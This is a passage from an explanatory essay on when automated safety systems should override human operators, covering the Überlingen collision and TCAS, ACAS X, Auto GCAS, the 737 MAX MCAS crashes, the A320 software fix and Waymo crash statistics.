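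### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154M and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling both. His colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years when traffic was light. Technical work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar screen. The telephone line to Friedrichshafen airport was also out of order, and his repeated attempts to call about a delayed Airbus kept him from watching the other two aircraft. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict coming and tried to phone him eleven times.

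The controller told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. The BFU reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS.

| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic | | |
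| 36 | Finishes speaking | TCAS: "climb, climb". The pilot is already pushing the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend". The pilot starts down within about two seconds |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction, then places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right, when it is on the left | Continues to descend | Continues to descend |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent". The pilot complies |
| 13 | Doesn't hear the Boeing's report because he is dealing with the Airbus | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
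| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The descent continues | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew had followed the controller's instruction to descend. An off-duty copilot sitting behind the Tupolev's pilots had noticed the contradiction at once and said that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. Nobody answered the copilot when he spoke up again 8 seconds before the collision.

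The aircraft collided because their crews were following two different sources. Either instruction would have worked if it had been the only one. If the Boeing had stayed level at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the two aircraft would have moved steadily apart.

The rules in force did not settle whether a TCAS advisory or the controller's instruction took priority. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, but also described correctly following the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. An ICAO annex warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it consisted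 mostly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that it mattered only when the controller was silent. The Tupolev's pilots had also never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator. The BFU thought they would probably have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

The BFU concluded that crews must follow a resolution advisory without delay and tell the controller afterwards, because pilots have no better basis for a decision in the time available. ICAO's rule now has the same effect. According to OPSGROUP, an association for flight operations staff, pilots must follow the advisory unless a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft. ICAO already told controllers in 2002 not to interfere once a pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. This did not help at Überlingen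 because the Boeing's report came too late, the controller missed it, and neither aircraft transmitted its advisories to the ground automatically.

### How often pilots obey

Pilots do not follow advisories consistently, despite a clear rule. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, two analysts at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, reports on radar data covering nine million flight hours. Crews followed only 38 percent of resolution advisories, and 58 percent were either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, puts the proportion flown in the opposite direction at 34 percent. Results were much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of responses were still wrong.

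Pilots complied especially poorly with instructions to climb or descend, the kind issued at Überlingen. FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30 percent, however long the instructions lasted. About half of the pilots failed to reach the required vertical speed, even though the analysts allowed a generous margin, and up to 22 percent went the wrong way.

These figures don't mean that most crews would have collided, and Eurocontrol acknowledged that its study could not directly determine whether the incorrect responses had made flying less safe. Many advisories come when there is no real danger. In several years of American data presented by Kochenderfer and colleagues, 51 percent of advisories concerned aircraft that were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions, and other routine procedures accounted for another 33 percent. A pilot who can see the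 other aircraft and expects it to pass safely below has some reason to doubt the advisory. Overruling it for that reason is the kind of exception Meehl described with the professor's broken leg, and may well be right on a clear afternoon. The habit of making such exceptions is dangerous at night, when pilots can easily misjudge another aircraft's height, or when the other crew is already responding to the opposite instruction.

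When one crew disobeys an advisory, the other crew is also less protected. If each of two crews independently disobeyed one advisory in ten, at least one would disobey in 19 percent of encounters (1 − 0.9²). Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that a number of aircraft fly in European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic advisories, so their crews get no instructions to obey.

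Airbus has responded by automating more of the avoidance manoeuvre. It describes one function that links the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) to the autopilot and flight director, to help crews follow an advisory correctly, and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. According to a press report carried by 50 Sky Shades, the company was partly concerned that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The second function may matter as much as the first, because crews have less reason to distrust warnings that are rarely needless.

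### The missing reversal

TCAS could in principle have rescued the Boeing even after the Tupolev's crew disobeyed. The software in both aircraft, version 7, could reverse an advisory if the situation changed, so the Boeing's crew could have received a new instruction to climb. Kochenderfer and colleagues state that this would have prevented the collision. No reversal came, because version 7 required all of the following:

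- At least 9 seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- Reversing would give a greater predicted separation than continuing, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft had already swapped places vertically, with more than 100 feet between them.

The Tupolev started about 50 feet above the Boeing but descended faster at first, and by 22 seconds before the collision the recorded altitudes put it slightly below. The Boeing then received an "increase descent" instruction and began to catch up. With 8 seconds left, the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart and descending at almost the same rate. By following its instructions, the Boeing's crew moved the situation further from the conditions for a reversal.

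The designers had a sensible reason for these conditions, since frequent reversals would have confused pilots and made them less willing to trust the system. But the conditions also blocked a necessary reversal, because they depended on the aircraft's relative positions and did not directly test whether the other crew was complying.

According to Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the American research centre that helped develop TCAS, engineers proposed a change to the reversal logic in 2004 after European observations had shown that it was weak when one aircraft didn't follow its advisory. The laboratory and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then examined the change with simulations meant to expose the limits of the logic, a much better test than AECL gave its repairs to the Therac-25. *TCAS II version 7.1* dates the approval of the resulting standard to June 2008 in the United States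 and September 2008 in Europe. By then, six years had passed since Überlingen, and airlines still had to install the new version, which is now compulsory in European airspace.

TCAS II version 7.1 checks whether an aircraft is responding correctly. Southeast Aerospace's *Avionics FAQ* explains that if it isn't, the system can reverse the advisory to the other, complying aircraft. An FAA booklet describes the change as an improvement for vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or descend together. The complying crew must still obey a second instruction that contradicts the first, possibly within seconds.

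Version 7.1 also fixed a problem with wording. The instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but many did the opposite. The new version replaced it with "level off, level off". The computer had been calculating the right manoeuvre, so checking only its calculations would have missed the problem.

### ACAS X and its table of costs

Kochenderfer and colleagues argued that the repaired reversal logic dealt with only one situation and that TCAS needed a more fundamental redesign. Its rules are based on pilots responding in a standard way, but radar recordings show that they often don't. ACAS X, the proposed successor, uses probabilities for how the aircraft may move and the pilots respond. Designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to disturbing the crew with an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. A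 computer then calculates which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

The method is called dynamic programming, and it starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. Let $V_t(s)$ be the lowest expected cost in situation $s$ with $t$ steps left. Then

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \left[ c(a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \right]$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of giving advisory $a$ and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. Giving no advisory also counts as an option, with a cost of zero.

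In a small invented example, each step lasts 10 seconds and the other aircraft flies level. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 8 for each step with an advisory. Without an advisory, the crew's aircraft stays at the same height with probability 0.8 and drifts 250 feet up or down with probability 0.1 each. After an advisory, the crew moves the aircraft 250 feet in the right direction (1,500 feet per minute) with probability 0.8 and does nothing with probability 0.2.

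Suppose the aircraft are at the same height with 10 seconds left. Giving no advisory has an expected cost of 0.8 × 100 = 80, while "climb" costs 8 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. If one's own aircraft is 250 feet higher, giving no advisory costs 0.1 × 100 = 10, and "climb" costs 8. The lower cost at each height is then used as the future cost for the step before. At the same height with 20 seconds left, "climb" costs 8 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 28 = 20, and giving no advisory costs 24.

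| Own height relative to the other aircraft | 20 seconds left | 10 seconds left | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet above | 0.8, no advisory | 0, no advisory | 0 |
| 250 feet above | 9.2, no advisory | 8, climb | 0 |
| Same height | 20, climb or descend | 28, climb or descend | 100, collision |

The values are mirrored when the aircraft is below the other one, with "descend" in place of "climb". At 250 feet above with 20 seconds left, the best choice is to wait, because an immediate "climb" would carry a penalty of 9.6 and the aircraft may drift apart without an advisory. The real calculation also produced such delays, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, waiting briefly can prevent an advisory that is unnecessary or would soon have to be reversed.

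The table also depends on what the designers assume about pilots. If crews in the example always obeyed, waiting would have the lowest penalty at the same height with 20 seconds left, 8 instead of 16. If there is a one-in-five chance that the crew doesn't respond, giving the advisory immediately is better because it leaves time for a second attempt. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer extended the method this way in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, because logic designed for a perfectly responsive pilot can become less safe when real pilots behave differently.

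The full table covers up to 10 million situations, but an ordinary desktop computer in 2012 could calculate it in about 10 minutes. Once a second during flight, the system estimates where the aircraft are, allows for uncertainty in its sensors and looks up the best action in the table.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in simulations using the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of about 46 percent. The article states a reduction of 47 percent in one place, which is close to this result, and 54 percent in another, which doesn't fit these figures. ACAS X also issued 40 percent fewer alerts overall and 78 percent fewer when aircraft were deliberately passing 1,000 feet apart. But it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS during approaches to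 parallel runways, an increase of more than a third, because the designers had not included such approaches in their model.

The increase on parallel approaches shows the main weakness of evidence from simulation. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* reports billions of simulated flight hours and versions for airliners, drones and helicopters. Simulation can supply far more hours than test flights, but it tests the system only in the kinds of encounter the designers thought to simulate.

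### Auto GCAS and the unconscious pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than TCAS by taking control of the aircraft. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn, and a warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

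Auto GCAS projects the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, so a system that intervened early would keep interrupting them, and they would want to switch it off. Under the design rules described by Air Combat Command, it therefore activates only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Defence Blog notes that it works without pilot input but that the pilot can override it.

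A trainee from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft. He later met the engineers and test pilots who had tested the system (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). Their squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the system's record covers more than one version.

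Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, gives the highest published count in *Auto GCAS*, which credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. These saves are impressive because each seems to have prevented a crash the pilot was not going to avoid. But a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any times it took control needlessly.

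The laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes of this kind. Twelve saves are too few to confirm that, so the claim has to rest mainly on flight tests and analysis. Even if those were the only 12 emergencies and the system handled every one, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about one in five, at the 95 percent confidence level.

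### Why these tasks suit machine authority

The collision-avoidance computer, TCAS, has a narrow task and measures most of what it needs. It uses distance, closing speed and altitude, and each unit also receives the manoeuvre selected for the other aircraft. A pilot looking for another aircraft at night usually has less information and only about half a minute to decide. Bainbridge warned that an operator who can't repeat a computer's calculation has little real authority. In a mid-air conflict, rules that tell pilots to comply with TCAS are therefore safer than rules that ask them to weigh two instructions against each other.

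Coordination is another reason to give TCAS instructions priority. Two crews with excellent judgement can still both climb or both descend, and they don't have time to negotiate. A predictable response matters more here than a slightly better manoeuvre that the other crew doesn't expect. With Auto GCAS there is no second crew, but the pilot may be unable to respond.

A needless intervention is also usually far less harmful than a missed one. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet annoys the crew and controller and may occasionally create a conflict with a third aircraft, but failing to prevent a collision can kill everyone on board. Both systems intervene only near the end of a developing emergency, and their authority stops once the danger has passed, so it is much easier to justify than machine authority over an entire flight.

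These systems can't be trusted over the pilot if their measurements are wrong. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and an airliner carries no backup TCAS unit. Pilots therefore still have to watch for other aircraft, and they must be able to disregard an advisory that would fly them into a mountain. A computer that moves the controls itself needs even more protection from bad data, because a false sensor reading can make it push a flyable aircraft towards the ground.

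## The Boeing 737 MAX and flight software acting on false data

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on a false sensor reading and pushed a flyable aircraft towards the ground, and 346 people died. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157. Collision-avoidance systems have a good claim to authority over pilots because they act briefly in an emergency that already exists, whereas MCAS created the emergency on these flights.

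### How one sensor could move the tail

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and no longer produces enough lift. Boeing added MCAS to the MAX, the latest version of the 737, to improve how the aircraft pitched at high angles of attack when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also trim the aircraft, which means adjusting the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

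The stabiliser's position runs from 0 units (fully nose-down) to 17. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, 2022), the official account of flight 302, states that MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. Over nine seconds that is about 2.4 degrees, consistent with the 2.5 units recorded during the first activation on that flight. MCAS used the trim rate meant for flight with the flaps down, even though it operated only with the flaps up.

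The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down in normal flight. A pilot's natural response was to interrupt it with the trim switches, but five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again if the reading was still high. To stop the cycle, the crew had to extend the flaps, engage the autopilot or use two cutout switches that disabled the stabiliser's electric motor.

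The false reading also made the problem harder to diagnose. It distorted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain had no indication that these problems and the repeated dropping of the nose all came from one sensor.

### Lion Air 610

Maintenance staff replaced the aircraft's left sensor in Denpasar, Bali, the day before the accident. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error. MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew completed the flight by turning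 the stabiliser's manual wheel.

After landing, the pilots reported some malfunctions but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The aircraft also lacked a working alert to show that its two sensors disagreed. The next morning, another crew flew the aircraft with the same fault.

The stick shaker started as flight 610 was leaving the runway. The two pilots' displays disagreed so much that the first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude. When the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic trim moved the nose down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which deactivated MCAS, then retracted them less than three minutes later. They apparently didn't know that the flaps affected MCAS, since neither the flight manual nor their training had covered the system.

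Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times, and the crew trimmed the nose back up each time. Meanwhile, the first officer was working through the unreliable airspeed checklist and answering repeated instructions to change heading. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser was to use the cutout switches, but neither pilot identified that fault.

The captain had kept the aircraft under control without understanding the fault. He then asked the first officer to take over, but apparently didn't explain how much trimming he had been doing. In the last minute, the first officer trimmed up for about 10 seconds in total, while MCAS trimmed down for more than 20. The stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the first officer was soon pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force.

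According to the Indonesian findings reproduced by AirInsight, relying on trained crew procedures was inappropriate because nothing immediately showed the pilots that the nose-down movement called for the runaway stabiliser procedure. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" instead of the more serious "hazardous", and that assumptions about how pilots would respond helped justify using a single sensor. The assumptions followed industry guidelines, and the design met the certification requirements.

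### Ethiopian 302 and the dispute over its crew

Shortly after flight 302 took off, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's stayed near 15. MCAS first activated once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected. The Ethiopian investigators reconstructed four activations from the flight recorder.

| Time since first activation | MCAS | Stabiliser | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
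| 0:00 | Trims down for 9 seconds | Moves from 4.6 to 2.1 units | Captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force, then trims up to 2.3 |
| 0:22 | Trims down for about 7 seconds | Returns to 2.3 after the crew's correction | Trims up for 9 seconds, then uses the cutout switches at about 0:38 |
| 0:43 | Commands nose-down trim | Doesn't move | Both pilots pull on the column |
| 3:21 | Trims down for about 5 seconds | Moves from 2.3 to 1.0 | Pulls, but can't raise the nose |

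The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving the stabiliser at 2.3 units, down from 4.6 before MCAS first activated. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and said it wasn't working. The aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and the force of the air on the tail probably made the wheel too hard to turn.

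For about two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled back on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. They then apparently returned the switches to their normal position, briefly trimmed the nose up twice and tried to engage the autopilot, which would have kept MCAS off, but it didn't engage. MCAS activated about five seconds after the last trim input, and the recording ended 23 seconds later.

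Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, published separate comments, which is highly unusual. According to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023), both wanted the report to cover human factors and the crew's shortcomings more fully.

There is good evidence for that criticism. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* states that thrust remained at the take-off setting while the crew found it increasingly difficult, and finally impossible, to oppose MCAS. The crew also restored the switches without first trimming up for longer, which allowed the fourth MCAS activation to start from a dangerous position. The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience, although the captain had more than 8,000.

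But the Ethiopian report also listed failures by Boeing among the contributing factors. According to the extract published by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, Boeing did not evaluate how the combination of alerts would affect whether pilots recognized the fault and which procedure they chose. The crew's mistakes help explain the crash but don't make the design acceptable. If a system depends on its operator to contain its failures, its safety has to be judged with ordinary operators, including inexperienced ones, and with all the alarms the failure sets off.

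### The interim fix that relied on pilots

Pilots had received new instructions before the Ethiopian crash. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive about the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Pulse Nigeria notes that the directive did not discuss MCAS. The software remained the same, so the directive could only reduce the danger by improving pilots' reactions. According to Aerospace America, FAA head Steve Dickson later defended the decision not to ground the aircraft immediately by saying the agency had believed the directive was sufficient.

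That December, the FAA completed a risk analysis using a method called TARAM. FlightGlobal reports that the analysis projected 15 fatal accidents over the MAX's service life if the flight control system stayed unchanged. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* puts the estimate at one crash every two or three years, which implies a service life of roughly 30 to 45 years.

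The estimate depended on how often the fault would occur and how often the crew would fail to cope. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{expected crashes} = N \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of false MCAS activations serious enough to need a rescue over the life of the fleet, and $q$ is the share of crews that fail. If $q$ is 0.01, then 15 crashes correspond to about 1,500 such emergencies. The result is very sensitive to $q$. If one crew in ten failed, the same emergencies would cause 150 crashes.

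SPAR-H, the method from the nuclear industry, also sets the probability of a wrong diagnosis at one in 100 before adjusting for difficult conditions. Its multipliers for extreme stress and high complexity would raise that probability to one in four, and the FAA's estimate to 375 crashes. Those multipliers are rough and come from a different industry, so 375 isn't a better forecast. The difference between the estimates shows how much the FAA's depended on pilots diagnosing an emergency about as well as people diagnose a fault under ordinary conditions.

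The Ethiopian crew took about 14 seconds to begin trimming up and about 38 to use the cutout switches. Of the three flights described here, only theirs took place after the directive. If 99 out of 100 crews would have coped, the first to be tested had only a 1 percent chance of failing. One case can't establish the true rate, but it is evidence against one that high. There had also been an earlier warning about the time limit. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the MAX for the US Congress, devoted part of its final report to a 10-second "catastrophic" test scenario involving one of Boeing's test pilots.

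Even a correct estimate would have been a poor reason for confidence in the directive, because the 15 crashes were expected if the software stayed the same, and the directive did not change the software. An expert panel of the US National Academies later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's process, although the agency declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel.

### What the redesign removed

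Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months after the second crash. The safety issues listed by the FAA (2022) include MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands after a reset and its authority over the trim, and Boeing made a change to address each.

| Change | Failure it removes |
|---|---|
| MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree | One false sensor can no longer start it |
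| MCAS activates only once in response to a false reading | A pilot's correction no longer leads to another activation |
| A maximum limit applies, which pilots can override with the control column | MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up |

The first change would have prevented both accidents, since the sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. MCAS becomes unavailable when the sensors disagree, but flying without it is much safer for pilots than having to counteract it.

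The other two changes matter if both sensors give the same wrong reading. Damage or ice could in principle affect both, a common-cause failure that comparing them would not detect. MCAS could then still activate by mistake, but only once, and the pilots could hold the nose up with the column. This repair is stronger than the early ones to the Therac-25 because it limits the harm even from a fault nobody foresaw.

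Boeing claimed that the changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". The claim is credible for repeated MCAS activations caused by one bad sensor. But none of the three changes stops a false reading from setting off the stick shaker or distorting the captain's airspeed. Boeing therefore updated the crew manuals and pilot training, and pilots still have to work out which instruments to trust.

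### One weakness across the Airbus A320 fleet

A later problem with the Airbus A320 family, the 737's main rival, shows how one weakness can affect thousands of aircraft. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320 after plane has sudden altitude* reported that at least 15 passengers went to hospital. American investigators later counted 22 injured, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. The aircraft dropped only 100 feet, but an abrupt change of pitch can injure people in the cabin even when the plane is in little danger of hitting the ground.

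In late November, Airbus said its analysis of the incident had found that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report, identifies the computer involved as the ELAC, which turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Thales, which makes the computer, replied that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that the software at issue was not Thales's responsibility. The radiation explanation is plausible, but it is harder to confirm than a broken sensor because radiation rarely leaves physical evidence.

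Airbus told airlines to make the change before each affected aircraft's next flight, apart from flights to a repair base, and the European regulator made the work compulsory. SDNA's *«Σταματήστε αμέσως τις πτήσεις»*, another Greek report, cites industry sources' estimate of about 6,000 affected aircraft, more than half of the roughly 11,300 in service. About two-thirds of them needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, which took around two hours. Hundreds of others were thought to need new hardware. American identified about 340 of its 480 aircraft as affected, Delta expected fewer than 50, and United said it had none.

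The aircraft shared the same weakness, so an intense burst of radiation could cause many of them to fail at once, although radiation strikes individual computers and would not normally affect them all at the same moment. Their combined flight record was also less reassuring than it might seem, because millions of hours under ordinary radiation provide little evidence of how the software behaves under extreme radiation.

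Shared software does make a shared fault quicker to repair. Airlines could correct most of the affected A320s in a few hours each, without depending on thousands of pilots to recognise a rare failure and react in time. The FAA's directive after the Lion Air crash reached every pilot but still relied on them to respond correctly, because it did not remove the fault from the aircraft.

An earlier version was an adequate replacement, which suggests that a software update had introduced the weakness or removed a protection against it. Returning to that version could also bring back any faults the update had fixed, so engineers still had to check that the old software was safe with the aircraft's current equipment.

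## Driverless taxi crash rates compared with human drivers

Like the Airbus A320s, driverless taxis run the same software across a whole fleet, but they have no pilot to catch software errors. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It has about 4,000 cars in more than ten cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Because the cars share streets with human drivers, researchers can compare them with humans much more directly than they could compare radiation machines or flight software with human operators.

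### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo counts only the miles its cars drive without a human driver, known as rider-only miles. Its crash data come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Data on human drivers' crashes come from police records, and the two sources define a crash differently. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Ordinary drivers generally have to report only crashes that cause injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those.

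Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that are easier to identify in both sources:

- Any reported injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo.
- An airbag deployment in any vehicle, with a separate count for the Waymo's own airbags.
- A serious injury or worse, meaning that the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death.

The human baseline covers passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then weights it by where its taxis drive, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. For example, if people have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. A taxi service that drives 70 percent of its miles in the centre should be compared with a baseline of 4.8.

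Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 percent of all injury crashes, so the true rate is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1 ÷ 0.68). Without this correction, Waymo's claimed reduction in injury crashes would still be 74 percent, rather than 82. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

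Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash. When two cars collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make Waymo's crash rate look about 1.7 times as high relative to that of human drivers.

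### The figures to June 2026

The newest release covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

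Waymo's previous release, which covered 220.6 million miles to March 2026, reported 94 percent fewer serious crashes than expected from human drivers. The published percentages imply three serious crashes in both releases, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers by March and 58 by June. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with a count as small as three. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true average extends to nearly nine crashes, which would still be 85 percent below the human rate. The latest count may still rise because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

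The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with the 169 expected for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the Waymo is probably the car in front in most of them.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. One car that wasn't qualified for freeways mistakenly entered one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which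 fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. These accounts rest largely on Waymo's own descriptions, so they are better evidence of the kinds of crash than of who was to blame.

### The IIHS study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to work out which driverless crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They filtered the reports as follows:

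1. They took 1,692 reports that all operators had filed between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents.
2. They dropped 239 incidents that took place off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes. In one such incident, the arm of a parking barrier had struck the car. Two more lacked a usable description, which left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, had the car carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22 percent.
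4. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so they calculated rates from its 64 remaining driverless crashes.

Those 64 crashes took place over 49.96 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 75).

The third step relies on judgement, and it removed 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. If the researchers had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, far above the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 crashes, which seems unlikely because operators mentioned police involvement in only 16 percent of the crashes judged unreportable. Adding back 16 percent of the 308 would still leave Waymo's rate 44 percent below that of human drivers. The researchers also counted every "maybe"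 against Waymo, and without those the reduction would have been 88 percent.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher according to the study and 4 percent higher according to the IIHS summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin result is too uncertain to be of much use because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 87 percent below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it claims 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

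### Why the two results differ

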